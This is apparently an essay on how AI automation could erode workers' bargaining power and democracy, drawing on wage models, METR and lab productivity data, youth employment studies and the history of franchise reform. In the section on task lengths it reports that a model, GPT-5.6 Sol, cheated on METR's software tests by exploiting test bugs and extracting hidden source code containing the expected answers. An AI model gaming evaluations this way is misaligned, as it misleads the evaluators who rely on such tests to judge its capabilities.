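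The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), thinks customers might create enough of this work without government help. He begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and started hiring more baristas per shop. His main argument is that people buy different things as they get richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat at least as much. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between industries, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. If AI makes manufactured goods almost free, he expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, where the person doing the job is part of what the customer is buying.

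Imas and a colleague tested part of this by having people bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Imas infers that people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce. He accepts that the labour share may fall, but not that it will fall to zero.

The historical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Spending moved towards services when hardly any service was possible without people, so we can't tell whether richer customers wanted human company or just haircuts and medical care. The evidence from the prints does separate these motives, but a taste for unique art may be a poor guide to how people would choose an accountant or a bus driver.

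Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, disagreed with Imas in a joint interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026. He thinks AI will most likely keep supplying new machine-made goods that compete for people's money, as past automation did. He imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that automation would soon give people all the horses, yoghurt and tents they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell admits that the opposite could happen with AI if people tire of machine-made goods faster than it can invent new ones.

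Imas agreed that nobody has the data to settle this. Researchers would have to find out, job by job, how much more customers would pay to keep a person involved. He thinks they should include jobs that machines mostly take over, such as a doctor's job when the only tasks left are explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient.

Even if Trammell is right about the share, a small part of a much larger total income could still pay these workers well.

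### Which matters for leverage?

Living standards depend more on the level of wages than on the labour share, and the two can move in opposite directions. Autor and Kausik (2026) note in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so wages rise if automation lowers the share but raises output per worker by more. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages there and in 11 other rich countries. The American estimate draws on 66 years of data, while those for the other countries are much less precise. All these estimates assume competitive markets. If the share fell because large firms gained power over their workers or customers, wages would fall too.

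In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces the labour share once AI can replace people fairly easily, but it reduces wages only if AI can replace people even more easily.

Workers' leverage depends on what other people would lose if they stopped working. In a competitive market, a worker's wage measures what her employer would lose if she alone left, but the power of a general strike depends on what everyone would lose if all workers left together. These two losses can be very different in Korinek and Suh's example with ten times as much capital as labour.

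| Tasks automated | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers stop | Output lost if all stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 6.8 | 84% | 48% | 100% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 9% | 5% | 100% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9% | 5% | 9% |

At 95% automation, wages have already collapsed, but nothing can be produced without people because a few essential tasks still need them. Individual workers would have little power, but together they would have a great deal if they could organise a strike while poor and persuade nearly everyone to join. That power would last until machines could do the last essential task, and wages would not change when it disappeared.

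The labour share is therefore a better guide to people's bargaining power than the wage, though it can greatly understate that power while any essential work still needs people. After full automation, it is exactly the share of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". In his model, with 10^30 operations per second of compute, people could be earning more than they did before AGI, yet output would fall by less than 1% if they all stopped working.

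High wages would still help people to save, buy assets and hold out in a dispute. But all the wage predictions in these models depend on competition making employers pay people the value their work adds. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then be paid less than this. If labour's share collapsed, people would find it harder to prevent this because they could no longer threaten to stop working, so wages could eventually fall even where the models predict that they would not.

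## How close are machines to replacing human work, and has labour lost value yet?

The models' predictions about wages depend heavily on how much work still needs people. Software development and AI research are good places to check this, partly because an AI that can't replace the people who build it is not yet AGI. AI agents, programs that carry out a task step by step with little supervision, are also better at this work than at most other work, and their developers have started to publish figures on how their own staff use them.

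### Task lengths

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research group that times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

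Models have since become too capable for the test to measure well. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ranges from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also sometimes cheated by exploiting bugs in the test instead of solving the task, and once extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR puts the model's horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counts these attempts, and trusts neither figure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also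 getting harder to measure.

Even if a model could reliably complete METR tasks that take people 12 hours, an employer couldn't necessarily dismiss someone whose projects take 12 hours. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real jobs. A computer can score every task, the model never has to coordinate with other agents, and few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. If an agent fails half the time, the employer also still needs someone who can identify the failures.

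### Research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often AI agents succeed at the company's real research work. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

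An employer replacing a worker needs a higher success rate than that. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. At Google, he puts the figure at about nine minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR's tasks that take a person four hours.

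Part of this gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Researchers probably also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam is right that the figures from real work, which are far lower, are the better guide to how close agents are to replacing workers.

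People at OpenAI now direct a lot of work done by AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the agents worked 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, whereas in June they worked fewer hours than people did. These figures count running time and don't measure results, and the agents rarely did any high-level planning.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. In November it reported that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR thinks roughly 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI, though it is very unsure of that number. Naam mentions an analysis by Imas and fellow economist Luis Garicano,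 in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle how close machines are to replacing human work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company's progress only doubled, so something other than the speed of individual employees must be limiting it.

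Staff mostly used the models as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply to METR from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on something closer to a whole job. It used the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would grade a conference submission.

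The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results outright, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the authors, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with it.

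Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and they had spent months on their own answers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the paper. But the marks were not close to the borderline. The agents lacked judgement about what was worth doing and when the work was good enough, which is much of what a senior researcher's salary pays for. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

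METR has also estimated when a person becomes better value than an AI agent, which is close to what an employer wants to know. It used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the contestants put in about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the budget above which a person would have been better value ranged from $0 to $3,300. In terms of the worked bargain, these agents improve the employer's outside option for small pieces of work, but hardly at all for large ones.

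### More code than people can check

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company before and after a "2x" mandate, as AI came to write about 90% of proposed changes to its software. A colleague normally reads each change before it is accepted. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read.

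At first this made human reviewers more valuable, as the wage models predict for work machines can't do. Then the company automated the reviewing as well. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. On these figures, about nine times as many changes now go through without any human review. The reviewers lost these decisions because there was too much to read, not because anyone took them away by force, much as the argument from inferiority predicts.

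The number of changes is a poor measure of useful software, so the company may have gained much less than the 3.1-fold increase suggests. AI-written changes were also larger, and took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to acceptance.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on employment. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

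| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89 instead of 110). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap comes from reduced hiring, since the rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in other jobs.

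The researchers also used Anthropic data on whether users of its Claude models handed over a task or worked on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks over. A typical difference between occupations in how much users handed over was associated with about 10% lower employment at ages 22 to 25, about 4% lower at 26 to 30, and barely lower employment above 40. Where users worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, and the gains were clearest among older workers.

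One possible reason is that recent graduates mostly bring textbook knowledge, which language models also have. Experienced workers know things that nobody has written down.

Other data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, which includes too many large firms to be typical. In a large government survey, it fell only 2 points behind, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

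### Remote work

Jobs that people can do on a laptop are exposed to AI, and people can also do them from home. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and finds that the link between AI and lower hiring of juniors becomes much weaker after accounting for working from home. Remote work probably reduces junior hiring because newcomers learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, which is harder at a distance, so firms with remote staff prefer people who need less training.

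The timing supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that juniors' share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out. Few employers used AI even a year later. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* quotes a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of American firms reported using it in September 2023. (Many employees may have used it without their firm counting itself as a user.)

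Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic, and that the early decline only returned them to their pre-pandemic level. Young people's employment in these jobs then fell about another 17 points relative to the least exposed ones, and kept falling into 2026. Adjusting for remote work shrinks the gap only from about 18 points to 15. The researchers also find the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

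Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference, cutting the gap to about 9 points. This may correct for something other than AI that hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

By contrast, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of the weak job market for young people. It doesn't explain why, even among occupations with few graduates, those more exposed to AI lost young workers while the others grew.

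AI can't have started the decline in junior hiring, but it explains better than remote work why the gap kept widening years after the pandemic. However, the two research teams get different results from different data, and neither can directly observe which firms stopped hiring because of AI.

### Pay, strikes and contracts

Employment figures don't measure bargaining power, because people can keep their jobs and still be able to demand less. In the payroll data, average base pay has so far followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with one employer, it rose a little more slowly in exposed jobs, as one would expect if employers had a better alternative to them. But starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in those jobs. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that are most exposed.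 Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent effect of exposure to AI.

These pay figures may understate how much the drop in hiring matters. Since 2022, firms have hired less, and fewer people have left their jobs, at all ages and levels of exposure. Someone who sees few vacancies elsewhere has worse alternatives to her current job, even if her employer has never thought of replacing her.

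Labour's share of national income is too crude a measure to help much yet in judging whether AI has reduced the value of labour. In the United States it fell substantially in the 2000s, long before language models, so a further fall would not be enough evidence that AI was the cause.

OpenAI's staff survey gives a more direct idea of how much a team depends on its people. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or four people on a team of ten. The question is hypothetical, and it compares losing all the agents with losing only some of the people. OpenAI has also kept hiring researchers, at least for its safety work.

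Workers have won some protection by striking. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and got a contract under which studios can't count AI as a writer or require writers to use it. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, won a 62% pay rise over six years, and then agreed a contract that rules out fully automated port equipment. Both groups had strong unions and struck while their employers still needed them. A firm that automates by not recruiting avoids almost all such conflict, because graduates who were never hired can't strike.

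### Telling help from replacement

Total employment has held up so far, which is consistent with both optimistic and pessimistic views. It should hold up if AI mainly makes people more productive, but also in the early stages of replacement. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise almost sevenfold before they collapse. Under the bargaining rule where an outside option matters only once it beats the existing deal, pay doesn't change until the machine is nearly good enough to replace the worker.

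The decline in junior jobs is also ambiguous. Firms may have found that they can do without juniors permanently, or they may be producing the same amount with fewer people for now and will hire again once lower prices bring in more customers. Junior hiring over the next few years will differ depending on which explanation is right.

| What to watch | If AI mainly complements people | If AI mainly replaces them |
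|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring in exposed jobs | Recovers as demand grows | Keeps falling |
| Employment of experienced workers | Holds up as models improve | Starts to fall as models gain judgement |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Rises faster than elsewhere | Falls behind |
| Output when staff leave or strike | Drops more than it used to | Barely drops |

The current evidence doesn't completely fit either column. The gap for young workers keeps widening but has not reached people over 40, and the evidence on pay slightly supports both columns. Researchers have the least data on the last row, which would be the most informative about leverage.

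Higher pay for experienced workers would not prove that they are safe from automation. If firms train fewer juniors, experienced workers will become scarce and expensive anyway, which gives employers a stronger reason to automate their work. A better sign would be new kinds of work that need people, appearing at least as fast as machines take over the old ones.

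## Did ordinary people gain political power because their work and military service were needed?

For most of the past 5,000 years, very few people had any say in who governed them. In 1830, at most 3% of people in England could vote. By 1928 nearly every British adult could, and most other Western countries had made similar changes. If rulers accepted wider voting rights because they needed people's work, taxes and military service, then replacing workers and soldiers with machines could weaken democracy. That risk may be smaller if rulers had other reasons.

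### Why money was not enough

It is puzzling that rich elites let poor people vote, since poor voters would probably tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did it to prevent revolution. Their model works like this:

1. A rich minority rules and sets taxes. The poor can't vote, but they can revolt, which destroys part of the economy and leaves them with the rest.
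2. Revolt is possible only at times, for instance when a war or a slump brings people onto the streets.
3. At such times the elite can offer the poor money. Once the danger has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this.
4. If chances to revolt are rare, a short spell of payments is worth less to the poor than a revolution.
5. The elite therefore has to offer something that lasts. Once the poor can vote, they are the majority and can set taxes themselves, even in quiet years.

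This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it later. In its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gives this problem as one reason harmful institutions often persist.

Suppose a country has 90 poor people who earn 5 a year each and ten rich people who earn 55 each. The government can tax income at up to 40% before people start hiding their income, and it divides the revenue equally among everyone. If the poor could vote, they would choose 40%, and each would end up with 7. A revolution would leave each of them with 6 and the rich with nothing. The table shows what payments from the rich are worth to a poor person if the payments stop whenever revolution is impossible. Values are expressed as the equivalent steady yearly income, with each year counting 10%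 less than the one before.

| When the poor could revolt | Value of the payments |
|---|---|
| One year in 20 | 5.3 |
| One year in two | 6.1 |
| Nine years in ten | 6.8 |

In the first case the payments are worth less than the 6 from a revolution, so the elite has to extend the vote. In the other two it can pay the poor and stay in power. The people who can most often threaten revolt are therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, with Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before democracy. Germany is an awkward example because men over 25 could already vote for a national parliament, although that parliament could not choose ministers.

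The dividing line is also less sharp than the original paper claimed. If revolt were possible in one year in ten, the poor would accept payments now as long as they were sure of getting the vote the next time revolt was possible. But the elite would then have the same reason to delay granting the vote again, so the model gives no simple prediction. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a published comment on their correction of this result. The basic point about promises still holds in the example when chances to revolt are rare enough.

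### What automation would change

The model assumes that every revolt succeeds, and it leaves out strikes and police. We can change the example so that revolts can fail. Suppose machines take over most work, total income stays the same, and the poor earn 1 each instead of 5. Suppose also that a failed revolt leaves the poor with nothing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income of a rich person | 55 | 91 |
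| Yearly cost to a rich person if the poor get the vote | 18 | 32 |
| Chance of success that makes a revolt worth trying | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 |

The poor now have so little to lose that they would revolt even with a much lower chance of success. Acemoglu and Robinson make a similar point about recessions in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. But democracy also costs the rich nearly twice as much, so they would spend more on repression to avoid it. If automated police and soldiers reduced the chance of a successful revolt to below one in six, the poor could no longer threaten the rich, and in this model they would get nothing.

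A strike hurts the elite without anyone taking up arms. How much it hurts them depends on how much output stops, and in Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, that could be less than 1% of output.

Voters might also demand higher taxes. The 40% limit exists because people can hide their income, but a large data centre is hard to hide. If voters could tax its owners at 70%, the owners would have more reason to keep them from voting.

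If machines made total income ten times as large, the rich could raise every poor person's income from 1 to 7 by giving up about 5% of the new total, which even a mildly generous elite might do. The poor would then live as well as they would have under democracy before automation, but they would depend on the elite staying generous.

### The Swing riots

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work. Riots spread across southern England over the following months. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses these "Swing riots" to test whether fear of revolt led to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote.

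Researchers can estimate the riots' effect because England held one general election just before most of them and another in spring 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot nearby raised the share of seats won by pro-reform candidates by about half a percentage point, after accounting for how the constituency had voted before. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect. Places that later had riots did not vote unusually strongly for reform in 1830, which suggests that they were not simply more radical to begin with.

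Across England, the reformers' share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. By the most cautious estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck describe that increase as about half of the total rise, but it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large. One of these methods uses only the differences in rioting explained by road distance from the village where the riots began.

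The study is convincing about that election, but Aidt and Franck identify four other points at which reform could have failed. The riots also don't explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually, though not in 1832.

The rioters got nothing from the Act, which raised the share of people who could vote from 2–3% to 4–6%. Courts had 19 of them hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia, and most farm labourers couldn't vote until after 1884. Aidt and Franck think existing voters feared that discontented middle-class people would use the riots to start a revolution, so they gave some of those people the vote.

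The rioters had influence because they were dangerous. The dependence argument doesn't explain that influence, since landowners had more labourers than they needed. People whose work has lost its value can therefore still frighten a government into reform, though the benefits may go to someone else.

Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known quotation about 1832 is weaker evidence. They report that the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The economist Martin Osborne checked the parliamentary record and shows, in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2017), that Acemoglu and Robinson joined two separate statements and gave the wrong year. He also thinks that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping electoral change, such as votes for all men. That fits most of the speech, but Grey also spoke of "violent disturbance",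 so the quotation doesn't settle what he feared.

Studies of other places, like those of the Swing riots, link unrest to democratic reform. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) summarises research on Africa which finds that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Rulers in Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands made democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But Democratic Audit also notes that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

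### Soldiers

Governments have often extended the vote during or soon after major wars. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) explains this as another commitment problem. Conscripts fight harder if victory will leave them better off. Rulers can promise them benefits, but soldiers may doubt that the promise will be kept after the war. If the soldiers can vote, they can secure those benefits themselves.

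Ticchi and Vindigni expect rulers to share power in return for military service mostly in countries that face a moderate threat from abroad. If the threat is small, rulers would rather risk defeat than share power. If it is very large, rulers can promise soldiers money instead, and soldiers can trust that promise because the rulers will go on needing them.

The number of soldiers rulers needed has changed with technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies became much larger in the nineteenth century because railways could move and supply them, and shrank in the late twentieth as weapons became more accurate at long range. Moritz von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review on automation and democracy, cites this study to support the idea that leaders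 gave people the vote in return for military service, but the study measures the size of armies, not who could vote.

Britain's 1918 reform partly fits the idea that people gained political power because their work and military service were needed. It gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, millions of whom had just fought, and to many women over 30. Women in their twenties, who had done much of the work in the weapons factories, waited another ten years. More than a million Indians also served in the First World War, but without gaining self-government. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting.

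### Scarce workers and serfs

If people gain power when others need their work, they should gain most when workers are scarce. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021) argues that where deaths were highest, landlords could no longer keep their serfs (peasants who were not free to leave), and more inclusive local government developed. In German-speaking central Europe, land was later owned more equally in the areas the plague had hit hardest. Voters in those areas were more independent of landowners in the nineteenth century, and a smaller share of voters there supported the Nazis in 1930 and July 1932.

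But almost six centuries separate the plague from those elections. The plague also travelled along trade routes, so the worst-hit areas may already have differed from others in ways that are hard to measure today.

In eastern Europe, peasants became less free while their labour was scarce. Between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries, landlords in Prussia, Poland and Russia tied peasants to their estates. The economist Evsey Domar argues in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that where land is plentiful, free peasants can farm for themselves, so nobody has to work for a landlord. A class of landowners who do no farm work can then survive only if the government stops peasants from leaving.

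Domar's reasoning doesn't explain why serfdom declined in England after the plague. The historian Robert Brenner (1976) pointed out that similar population losses had opposite results in eastern and western Europe, so a scarcity of workers alone could not have decided the outcome. He thought it depended on how well peasants could resist their lords, and that western villages were better organised.

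Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show that a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. When workers are scarce, what each one produces is worth more, so employers gain more by forcing people to work. But scarcity also improves what workers can get elsewhere, which makes them harder to keep. Which effect is stronger depends on whether workers have somewhere else to go and can get there.

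The worked bargaining example assumed that the worker could quit. A serf's outside option was what he could expect if he ran away, given the risk of capture. Enslaved people in the American South were worth a great deal of money to their owners, but the law gave them almost no power. The dependence argument therefore has to include the condition that people gain from being useful only if they can stop working. Automation would also remove one danger, because nobody would have a reason to enslave people whose work was worthless.

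### Other reasons to extend the vote

Elites may have extended the vote without any threat. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that politicians can win a small electorate by doing favours for the few voters who might change sides. Favours would cost too much in a large electorate, so politicians compete by offering things that help everyone, such as sewers. Most existing voters may prefer a larger electorate, because the favours in a small one usually go to somebody else.

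*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* argues that the Whigs extended the vote in 1832 mainly to limit the power of the Crown, since property owners were independent enough to stand up to it. The paper also points out that neither redistribution nor spending on public health began until decades later. This counts against both Acemoglu and Robinson's account of 1832 and Lizzeri and Persico's.

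Acemoglu and Robinson's account works better for the reforms of 1867 and 1884, which gave the vote to many working-class men. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. A rival explanation for the 1867 reform is that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli hoped the new voters would support his party. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the reform added far more voters in towns, where the Conservatives were weak, than in the countryside, and that the Conservatives lost the next election. The loss doesn't rule out the rival explanation, though, because Disraeli could have hoped to win the new voters and failed.

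Daniel Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choices by elites explain at most a third. In the rest, rulers were trying to stay in power and made a mistake, such as calling an election they then lost, starting a war, ignoring protests or beginning small reforms they then lost control of.

If Treisman is right, most democracies did not begin as a bargain in which elites granted the vote in exchange for peace. But a mistake brings down a ruler only if people can take advantage of it, which requires crowds to fill the streets and soldiers to refuse to shoot. With automated police and soldiers, a ruler might make the same mistake and survive it. Treisman's evidence therefore weakens the bargain theory much more than it weakens the worry that automation would reduce people's power.

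Changing values mattered as well. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that these were the main reason British women, half of the adult population, won the vote, since the suffragettes were never likely to start a revolution. They add that votes for women did little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so the elite had little to lose by agreeing.

### Is democracy a fad?

In *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Ben Garfinkel (2021) applies these theories to AI. He thinks industrialisation made elites less afraid of democracy and more afraid of unrest. A factory is harder to divide among the poor than an estate, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Tax-funded schools also give employers better workers. Unrest is more threatening because crowds can gather more easily in cities, mass armies arm ordinary people, and a strike in one industry can stop several others.

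Garfinkel expects full automation to undo most of this. Strikes and refusing to fight would become useless, and machines could put down protests. Many people might live on welfare payments, and it would be obvious that the rich no longer earned their money by working. Voters might then demand radical redistribution, which would harm production less than it would today. If people and states still exist in a thousand years, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies.

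Garfinkel bases this partly on the long-run record, in which democracy was rare for about 5,000 years and has been common for about 200. A reader objected that some trends that had lasted two centuries continued for much longer, and would stay closer to even odds until someone had counted how many did. The objection seems reasonable, and Garfinkel called it a great comment.

The same record also suggests that rulers' dependence on people isn't enough to give those people political power. Kings and emperors needed peasants' work and taxes throughout those 5,000 years, yet peasants almost never chose their rulers. Something else must have changed, perhaps people's ability to organise, the size of armies, the value of education, or beliefs about who should rule. Automation would probably make large armies and educated workers less necessary. It wouldn't automatically change people's beliefs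 or stop them from organising, although governments could use AI to try to do both.

Von Knebel also expects automation to threaten democracy, but he doubts that democracy arose mainly from fear of revolt. His main evidence is that countries where more citizens own guns are hardly more likely to be democracies. This is a poor test, because the Swing rioters broke machines with hammers and a general strike needs no weapons.

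Von Knebel's review is more useful where it separates the rise of democracies from their survival. He suggests that they lasted partly because they outperformed dictatorships. He cites estimates that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic, and research finding that democracies tend to win their wars and make better use of information. He argues that AI could help dictatorships catch up, for instance by processing the volume of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. But few rulers would give up power to make their country 20% richer. Better performance protects democracy mainly if dictatorships lose wars or if their people notice that their country is falling behind.

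### Keeping the vote

For simplicity, Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. They argue that doing so is difficult once people have formed political parties, but it has happened. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. In Louisiana, about 130,000 Black voters were registered in 1896 and only 1,342 in 1904. White landowners needed Black workers as much as before, but that was not enough to preserve these workers' right to vote after the federal government stopped protecting it.

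Even if mass armies helped create democracy, people have kept the vote after governments came to need fewer soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and France and Germany did so later. Their armies are now far smaller than in the 1950s, and nobody lost the vote as a result.

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization: Theories and Facts*, also found that the conditions for creating and keeping democracy differ. Getting richer did little to make dictatorships democratic, but democracies in rich countries almost never collapsed. At that time, no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. According to a later study that von Knebel cites, economic development makes democracies less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but it doesn't help those that have started, and only about a fifth of these avoid a breakdown.

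AI could make countries much richer, so it matters why wealth protects democracy. If it does so because people in rich countries can lose an election and still live well, the protection might last after automation. If it does so because most adults have jobs and pay taxes, and so have something to lose and can withhold their work and taxes, the protection could disappear even while average income soared. We can't tell which explanation is right by looking at rich democracies, because all of them still rely on most adults to work. Some countries that depend on oil income rely on their citizens' work much less.

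## Do oil states show what happens when governments stop needing their workers?

Some governments already get their income mostly from something other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because economists use "rent" for income from owning something scarce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) uses the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, in which the money comes from foreigners, goes straight to the state, and takes only a few people to earn. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and several other countries have at times got more than half of their government revenue from oil.

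Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think AGI would put governments everywhere in a similar position. Their version of the dependence argument, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), has five steps:

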